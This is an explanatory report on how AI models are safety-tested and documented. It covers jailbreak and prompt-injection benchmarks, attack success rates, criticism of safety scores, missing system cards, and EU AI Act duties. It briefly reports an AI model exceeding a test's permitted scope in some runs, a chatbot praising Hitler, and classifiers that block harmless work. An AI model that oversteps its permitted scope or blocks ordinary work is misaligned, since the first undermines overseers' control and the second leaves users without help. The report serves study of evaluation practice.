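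The chatbot was the same in both cases, so an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. Automation made large tests easier to run, but the researchers could find only the kinds of harm their classifier recognised. A customer could not compare Anthropic's results with DeepMind's, because the two teams had used different attackers, targets and graders.

### HarmBench, AILuminate and Inspect

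Mantas Mazeika and colleagues created HarmBench (2024) to allow such comparisons. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text only and 110 that also involve an image, in categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. A tester runs an attack for each behaviour, and a language model trained as a classifier checks whether the answer performs the behaviour. For copyright cases, software compares the output with the protected text. The score is the share of attacks that succeed.

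Mazeika and colleagues found that the length allowed for a model's answers could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so they kept it constant. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked against all of them, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were not more robust than smaller ones in the same family.

Academic researchers and security companies use HarmBench to compare attacks and defences. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) combined it with XSTest and three other benchmarks to test 24 prominent models. They wanted a standard set of benchmarks because each developer reported its own narrow selection. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models as of March 2024. HarmBench is public, so a developer can train a model on the behaviours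 it tests.

AILuminate is partly secret for this reason. MLCommons, an industry consortium known for speed tests of AI hardware, released it in December 2024. It has 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified specialist advice. Half the prompts are public, for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for official tests. Several grader models jointly judge the answers. MLCommons then turns the share of unacceptable answers into a grade, mostly by comparing it with the share from a reference system built from freely available models. The last column shows the grades for a hypothetical reference system that gives unacceptable answers 2% of the time.

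| Grade | Unacceptable answers | If the reference system's rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Under 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |

A buyer can understand such grades without knowing what an attack success rate is. But a model graded "Good" is only about as safe as the reference system, which may not be safe enough for a children's app. MLCommons published grades for models from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none earned "Excellent" at the launch. The original prompts are single messages with no attempt to get around the model's safeguards. In October 2025 MLCommons added a draft test with such attempts, and 39 text models scored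 about 20 percentage points lower on safety on average.

The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect in May 2024 as free software for writing and running evaluations. A tester supplies a dataset of tasks, a solver (the steps the model follows to attempt each task, including any tools it may use) and a scorer that marks the result. The tester also chooses how many times to repeat each task and whether to report the average score or count the task as passed if any attempt succeeds. Inspect saves a full record of each run, so others can read what the model did and check the marks. The institute, its American counterpart, METR and Apollo Research all use Inspect for their tests. Two Inspect results may not be comparable if the testers chose different attackers, numbers of repeats or scorers.

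A newer ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published in December, combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless requests on the same subjects into one score, with more weight on the refusals. It covers only harms that almost everybody condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias. The company tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs freely downloadable models without any safety filters. This reasonably imitates what a motivated attacker would face, but a downloadable model's low score may reflect the missing filters as much as the model itself.

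### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose that an attack has a 1% chance of success on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Real attempts are rarely independent, mainly because some cases are much easier than others. For example, suppose two hypothetical models are tested on the same 100 harmful requests. Model A has a 1% chance of complying each time it gets any one of the requests. Model B always complies with one request and never with the other 99. Both have an attack success rate of 1% on the first try. After 100 tries at each request, model A will have complied with about 63 of them at least once, and model B with only one.

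The published results lie between these extremes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a prompt injection test from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and over 99% with 100. The US institute found something similar in January 2025 when it repeated attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, whereas independent attempts would have brought it close to 100%.

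Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts. In the same American study, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. This fits Carlini and colleagues' earlier advice to design a new attack for each defence.

Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, a model that gives 100 harmless answers to a request has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. The model could then look weak only because of the grader's mistakes.

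Readers can therefore learn very little from an attack success rate reported without the number of attempts. The relevant number depends on the attacker's situation. A person with a chatbot account may get a few dozen tries before the company notices and bans them. Somebody who plants an instruction on a popular web page gets a new try with every agent that visits.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

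Anthropic gave unusually detailed prompt injection results in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that the card breaks them down by product, number of attempts and safeguards. The table adds results for three later models. The figures for Mythos Preview are approximate and come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of its system card. Those for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from an article by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) about Anthropic's June system card.

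| Model and test | Extra safeguards | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | No | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | No | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same | Yes | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding in a restricted environment | No | 200 | 0% |
| Mythos Preview, Gray Swan benchmark, 19 scenarios | Not given | 1 | About 0.1% |
| The same | Not given | 100 | Close to zero |
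| Fable 5, coding, attacks that adapt to the model | Not given | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8, the same test | Not given | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |

Anthropic could truthfully have reported that Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards, failed 0%, 17.8% or 78.6% of the time, depending on the test and the number of attempts attackers were allowed. In the computer-use test, the safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded within 200 attempts. These results are more worrying for a company that wants the model to click through unfamiliar websites than for one that wants it to write code in a closed environment.

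The 0.41% rate reported for Fable 5 is ambiguous. If it is the chance that each attempt succeeds, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 is far more robust. Either way, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the same test. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

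OpenAI gave less detail for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* notes that the model scored 96.3% on OpenAI's prompt injection test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking. The failure rate thus rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI did not describe what it was measuring, and thought that a test was too easy to be realistic if a model could score 99.8% on it. Both criticisms seem fair, but the drop is still informative because OpenAI ran the same test on both models.

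The UK institute has published some of the largest independent tests. In 2025 it helped Gray Swan run a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Most agents broke most of the rules they were supposed to follow within 10 to 100 attempts, so the 3% average understates how vulnerable they were. Gray Swan built its benchmark from the successful attacks.

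In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute measured expert time instead of attempts. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, and found one in every system they tested. For biological misuse, finding one took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later, both with the developers' safeguards on. Expert hours are easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage is, but the result depends heavily on who the experts are.

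Some of the institute's tests run with safeguards switched off, to see what the model does without them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test of Mythos 5, in which the model went beyond the test's permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. The model misbehaved without an attacker, and the rate doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, because they were off.

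Safeguards can also be too strict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, so its classifiers would continue to block some harmless work. Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreak. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks in early use, and Anthropic called its new safeguards equally robust. The drop in blocks is an improvement only if that claim is true, because a weaker filter would also block less.

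Newer models do not improve on every measure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz noted that scores had slipped on some of Anthropic's tests of harmful and harmless requests. He was not very worried, partly because he suspected that in many cases the model was right and the marking scheme was wrong.

### Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026

Anthropic published advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations on 13 November 2026. Its earlier *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had warned that many existing evaluations were poor indicators of either capability or safety. The new advice focuses on tests that produce believable scores but measure the wrong thing.

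Refusal rates are the main example of a misleading safety score. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it would leave a desperate person without support or directions to human help. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company as writing that in a crisis "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants a model to help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the details that would make harm easier. A grader who can only mark "refused" or "complied" will misjudge many of these answers.

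Anthropic also wants tests to use longer conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may give in by the fifth. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the method, in which one model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This rule is stricter than averaging over answers. A model with a 2% chance of a bad answer at each turn will fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations if the turns are independent.

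Longer tests can also change which model looks safest. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested leading commercial models with single messages and with whole conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, but anyone with access to the models could repeat the comparison.

The advice on automated graders may be the most useful part. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that LLM graders may overlook harmful information, prefer long answers and favour models from their own developer. A grader may also pass a dangerous answer because the answer includes a warning. Anthropic therefore wants developers to check their graders against human experts.

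A single rate of agreement with experts is not enough to judge a grader. Suppose experts consider 20 of 1,000 answers harmful. A grader that approves everything would agree with them 98% of the time and miss every harmful answer. Developers need to report separately how many harmful answers the grader missed and how many harmless ones it flagged, just as Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate error rates on a model card. The experts also have to agree with one another first, and the reviewers in Ganguli's study often did not.

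Anthropic recommends reporting statistical uncertainty and enough about the set-up for others to repeat the test. In a related document, it suggests at least 1,000 different items for simple single-message tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. At a failure rate of 5%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 items and 4.3 with 100. With only 100 items, an apparent drop in the failure rate from 7% to 4% could easily be due to chance.

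These recommendations come from Anthropic, which designs, runs and publishes tests of its own products. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else has to follow them. They are useful because readers can now check Anthropic's next system card against them.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues questioned whether many safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. They scored dozens of language models on general capability, using the weighted combination of ordinary benchmarks that best captured the differences between the models. They calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with these scores. Several correlated closely, including results on TruthfulQA, which OpenAI had used to show progress in GPT-4. A developer can make its model look safer on such a benchmark just by making it more capable.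 The researchers used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress.

The pattern differed between tests. Resistance to jailbreaks was only weakly related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful. A model that understands a medical question better may give safer answers, and a patient benefits from them whether they came from safety research or extra computing power. The correlation could also arise because the companies that build the most capable models can afford the most safety training. But Ren and colleagues' objection holds for anyone deciding which safety research to fund, because a score that would have risen anyway is poor evidence that the research worked.

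Researchers still disagree about how attack success rates relate to a model's capability. Conley and Chang say that analyses of many studies link success rates for single-message attacks to growing capability and not to real progress in safety. In the HarmBench tests and the Gray Swan competition, however, robustness had little connection to a model's size or ability. The kind of attack may explain much of this difference, because recognising a plainly harmful message depends partly on understanding it, while resisting a determined attacker probably takes more than understanding.

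A developer can also weaken a good benchmark by using it too often. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that Anthropic appeared to have run the same evaluations on many versions of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide further training. The released version was then bound to pass most of the evaluations, whether or not the underlying problem had gone away. A hidden set of prompts, such as the one MLCommons keeps, helps only if the developer cannot run it repeatedly.

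Even a fresh test covers only a small part of the situations that may arise in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very hard to ensure that results were informative much beyond the tested settings. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis suggests reading evaluations as a scientist reads an experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims that supports. For example, 200 failed attacks on a coding agent support a claim about those attacks in that environment, but do not establish that the agent is secure.

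There is some evidence that fixed tests are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of how often models respected warnings in tests and in real use. The rates differed, and some models did better in real use than in tests, but models with higher test scores also tended to behave better in real use.

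## 2025 and 2026: late, missing and incomplete reports

The companies that promised to publish safety reports had set no deadline for them. Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI released four prominent products without a safety report.

| Release | Available from | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | The first release was limited |
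| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March | Mid-April, six pages | The model was a preview |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Mid-April | None planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | None at launch | An adviser said that xAI had run tests |

### Deep Research

Deep Research is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced it on 2 February for ChatGPT Pro subscribers. It ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. The White House promise covered models more powerful than any already available, so it plausibly applied to Deep Research.

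OpenAI said that it had tested the system before launch, rated it medium risk, and would publish a system card when it gave access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. In *We're in Deep Research*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarised this position as "this is a limited release and doesn't really count". His impression, which he stressed was unconfirmed, was that OpenAI had rushed the launch because of R1, a rival model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

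OpenAI kept its promise about the card and published it on 25 February, the day Plus subscribers began to get access, according to Willison (2025). By then, people had been paying to use the product for 23 days. OpenAI had not always waited to publish documentation when a release was limited. It published a list of DALL·E 2's dangers on the day it announced that model, when only a few hundred people could use it.

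OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) contained information that early customers could have used. It rated the system medium risk in all four categories, including cybersecurity, where no earlier OpenAI model had scored above low. It also gave results for prompt injection, a danger for an agent that reads unfamiliar web pages. In tests with text, planted instructions worked 1.5% to 4% of the time before OpenAI added safeguards and at most 0.5% afterwards. In tests that included images, they worked 5% to 19% of the time before and at most 2.6% afterwards. However, OpenAI ran each image attack only 32 to 39 times on the safeguarded version, too few to rule out a failure rate of 5%.

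A card can also be published on time but report results from a different version of the model than the one released. Mowshowitz had made this complaint about OpenAI's card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed the promises Google seemed to have broken: the White House commitments, a code of conduct the G7 drew up in October 2023, and the Seoul commitments.

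Google also did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. It had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini, and in Seoul it had promised to explain how outsiders took part in its risk assessments.

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the launch, and it was six pages long. Google told Kahn and Nolan (2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*) that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It classed the model as a preview and said it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version. That position is defensible, because the commitments set no date. But a preview can still reach many people, and Google was making this one widely available to American college students.

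Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". It lacked, for example, details of attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. He thought Google either had not finished its safety tests or was holding back the results until the full release. The public would have been using a partly tested model only in the first case, and readers could not tell from the card which was true.

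Google also said it would publish its more complete reports "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out specialised versions, such as those trained further for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on. Meta's card for its new Llama 4 model was about as long and drew similar criticism.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April and said it would not publish a safety report for the model. It did publish one for o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models released at about the same time that beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's 2023 statement that it would prioritize testing models more powerful than the industry's frontier, and to its new Preparedness Framework, which focuses on severe harms.

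OpenAI had a good case under the wording of the White House promise, probably the best of the three companies. But customers do not choose models by whether they are at the frontier. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which many businesses were using and which OpenAI had rated medium risk. Outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 would have received a higher rating. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether a company needs to test models of this kind, but he objected that OpenAI had backed away from an earlier commitment without clearly saying so.

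SplxAI, which sells red teaming and so had a commercial interest in finding problems, built an imitation financial adviser with 11 security rules and tested it in more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow deliberate misuse. However, SplxAI had written the chatbot's instructions for GPT-4o, and the results improved after its researchers spent four to five hours writing new ones from scratch, following OpenAI's advice. The test is therefore better evidence of what happens when a business switches models without rewriting its instructions than of how GPT-4.1 performs at its best. Many businesses probably do this, and they could have learned from a safety report how much it mattered.

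### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the date given in Promptfoo's *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025). It had not published safety reports for earlier versions of Grok either, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI had never joined the White House commitments, but it had made the similar promise in Seoul.

The company did not answer Fortune's questions. Dan Hendrycks, who had built ImageNet-C and now advised xAI on safety, denied that xAI had done no testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results, so outsiders could not check his answer. Researchers at two competitors criticized xAI. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Futurism quoted a similar complaint from Boaz Barak,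 a safety researcher at OpenAI, which had itself declined to publish a report three months earlier.

Shortly before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had also publicly praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI explained that when people asked the model what it thought, it searched for the views of the company or its owner. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a joke about the MechaHitler incident. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the new ones. Tests of whether Grok could help somebody make a weapon would be unlikely to reveal these habits, so a system card limited to dangerous capabilities might have omitted them too.

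xAI did eventually publish a first model card, together with a risk management framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* was disappointed by the card and much harsher about the framework. xAI had said that it would accept a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on a benchmark called MASK, which, in AI Lab Watch's view, has almost nothing to do with the kind of misaligned behaviour that could cause a catastrophe. By April 2026 the company's reports looked more like those of its rivals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and describes the tests for each. The introduction calls the document a model card.

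### Counting what companies disclose

Several groups have tried to measure how much the industry as a whole discloses, which arguments about single releases don't show. Their results depend heavily on what they chose to count.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on their disclosure practices. For the May 2024 edition, the developers supplied the information themselves. This can reveal unpublished facts, but it relies on companies to cooperate and describe themselves accurately.

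The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, also judges how good companies' safety plans are. According to Nolan, its Summer 2025 AI Safety Index found that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent, but that no major company was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced models. All of them lacked robust strategies, particularly for assessing risks and controlling their systems. Such verdicts are closer to what the public wants to know than a count of disclosures is, but they involve more judgement, and other experts could reasonably disagree.

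Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used only public documents for *AI Transparency Atlas*. They first examined the documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. A regulator would have trouble finding the same section across many cards to compare it.

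Over 90% of the 100 cards gave evaluation metrics, whereas the earlier study of 32,111 cards found evaluation sections in only 15.4%. This difference does not establish an improvement, because the newer sample is small, and its compilers chose it to cover many types of model and counted superficial mentions as well as detailed accounts. About 65% of the 100 cards mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

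Mamirov and colleagues then automatically scored the documentation of 50 models. Software searched the web for each item on a list, and three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The exercise cost less than $3. Safety evaluations counted for 25% of the total score and critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, for another 20%. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

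The largest gaps concerned deception, hallucinations and child safety. Each was worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. The models lost 148 points (74%) for deception, 124 (62%) for hallucinations and 116 (58%) for child safety.

The ranking is less useful than these gaps. xAI came near the top in the year it launched Grok 4 with no report, because the score measures how complete the documentation is, not whether it was published on time. The score also doesn't measure how well a model performs. A developer that reports in detail that its model invents facts half the time gets full marks for hallucinations, while one that has fixed the problem but doesn't report it gets none. The weights are debatable too, since describing a model's architecture earns four points and reporting the results of red teaming earns one.

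In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported that 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the particular model. Nine (1.1%) had one by launch. SemiAnalysis counted specific results on topics such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, which leaves 13 unexplained.

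These figures show how little Chinese developers publish, but not how much they test, because they may keep results private. The count also treats every release alike, so a minor variant counts as much as a flagship. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. Those companies have published reports on some of their major models, but a count of all their releases would probably include many without one, judging by GPT-4.1. SemiAnalysis's more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests of all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

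### Standards for reporting tests

Published results may leave out what readers need to interpret them, so researchers have proposed several standard reporting formats. STREAM covers chemical and biological tests, where readers often cannot judge how thorough a developer was. Audit Cards record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who carried it out and what access they had. These details can change what a result means, as they did with ARC's test of GPT-4.

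In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) called for a short summary of all the tests on a general-purpose model. They reviewed 68 papers and concluded that readers often could not repeat evaluations, find and understand the results, or hold anyone responsible for them. They noted that the original model card did not require developers to link each score to the benchmark, measure and prompting method used, and had no dedicated place for safety tests.

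An EvalCard has a row for each of these results. The card for OLMo 2, a small open model, reports a score of 85.1 on a set of school mathematics problems when the prompt included eight worked examples. Without that detail, a customer might expect the same performance without examples in the prompt. EvalCards also list the languages the developer tested and any outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues want each card to come with a way to challenge its claims.

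Empty rows are also useful because they show omissions that a reader could easily overlook in a long technical report. When Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from Alibaba, they had no entries for safety evaluations or outside assessments, and they could not name the measure used for six of the 11 capability scores.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) brings together results for the same model that are scattered across developers' reports, rankings and research papers. It argues that most earlier formats remained proposals because somebody had to fill them in by hand. Its system collects existing records automatically and traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring rule behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The system also warns readers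 when a result lacks the settings needed to repeat it, has little documentation, comes only from the developer, or conflicts with results from other sources.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different set-ups may explain many of these differences, and results reported by several organisations may not be typical. Even so, a score in a system card is usually one that nobody else has published, and it usually comes without all the settings needed to reproduce it.

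These formats improve reports that developers have already decided to publish. They would have made Google's six-page report more informative, but they could not have made xAI write one in July 2025. In April 2025, Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept failing to meet their own commitments, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies could not shirk.

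## 2023 to 2026: documentation and testing become legal duties

When Bankston called in April 2025 for transparency rules that companies could not avoid, the European Union had already passed such a law and California was considering one. American officials had also examined model cards and system cards and concluded that voluntary publication was producing documents nobody could compare.

### American guidance

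In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, NIST proposed that these organisations disclose more about a system, including its training data and model, and about its use, including harmful incidents.

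In this part of its report on AI accountability, NTIA described datasheets, model cards and system cards as a family of documents for structured disclosure. Its summary of a model card followed Mitchell and colleagues closely and included performance for each affected group. Many developers said that they followed the same proposal, but NTIA found that the results varied greatly:

- Meta gave a percentage breakdown of the training data for its LLaMA model. For Llama 2, it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data.
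- Google published a card for PaLM 2 with little detail about the training data, and nothing for Bard, the chatbot that used the model.
- BigScience, an open research project, published a short model card for its BLOOMZ model, a detailed card for the dataset and a technical paper.

NTIA pointed out that when a detail was missing, readers could not tell whether the company had hidden it or did not know it. Many of the organisations that commented to the agency thought the documents were useful but needed standards. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, called long cards "incredibly important" but said they were not serving users or affected communities. Data & Society, a research institute, described documentation practices without binding rules as "voluntary, scattered, and wholly unsynchronized". NTIA suggested that the government could help people find disclosures, as it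 does with EDGAR, the public database of American companies' financial filings. But neither NIST's framework nor NTIA's report required companies to publish anything.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and form part of many different products. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the provider of such a model must:

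- keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
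- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the training summary has to be public. Annex XI of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets the minimum contents of the documentation for authorities, and Annex XII does the same for downstream providers, the companies that build on the model. Annex XII covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, size, licence and training data, among other things, but does not mention evaluation results.

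Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models.

Article 53 leaves many practical details open, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a European Commission web page, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

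The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide on a website about the EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's transparency chapter contains a form that covers Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the group that drafted it. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has tick boxes showing who may see each answer:

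| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type and source of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training methods and design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for addressing bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
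| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

Downstream providers should receive the information intended for them without requesting it. Authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis and purpose, and the AI Office may request only what is strictly necessary for the task. Everyone who receives the information must protect trade secrets. The public has no right to see the form, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) states that signatories are "encouraged to consider" publishing some or all of it.

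The form has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53 includes them in the technical documentation. A company could therefore fill in every box without recording how well its model works. Oliver and Bommasani note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a form completed this way might not satisfy the law. Downstream providers can request further information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, and should normally get it within 14 days. That information could include test results, but the providers have to know what to request.

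The field for intended use also requires less than the original model card, which was supposed to list both intended and unsuitable uses. A company completing the form may list only one or the other. If it lists only prohibited uses, a hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes may learn that the model must not be used for weapons research, but not whether it suits medical text.

### What the AI Office sees and the public does not

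The AI Act has further rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could have a significant effect across the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. People who drafted the Code's safety chapter said in a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

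Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Red teaming, which OpenAI had done voluntarily for GPT-4, thus became a legal duty for providers of the most advanced models.

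The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code appeared, but it agreed to consider manipulation when it signed the Code.

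The main document is the Safety and Security Model Report. It covers much of the same ground as a system card but is for the AI Office:

| | Model Report under the Code | Ordinary system card |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The AI Office | Anyone |
| Deadline | Market release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | The developer's choice, unless a law or promise sets one |
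| Contents | A prescribed list | The developer's choice, with the same exception |
| Examples of model output | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Examples that the developer selects |
| Redactions | Only where national security law requires them | The developer's choice |
| Updates | At least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with some exceptions | No general rule |

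The random samples address a weakness of the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI picked the examples to illustrate particular concerns. But five samples are very few. If a model fails in 10% of cases, five random samples will contain no failure 59% of the time. The AI Office can request more samples.

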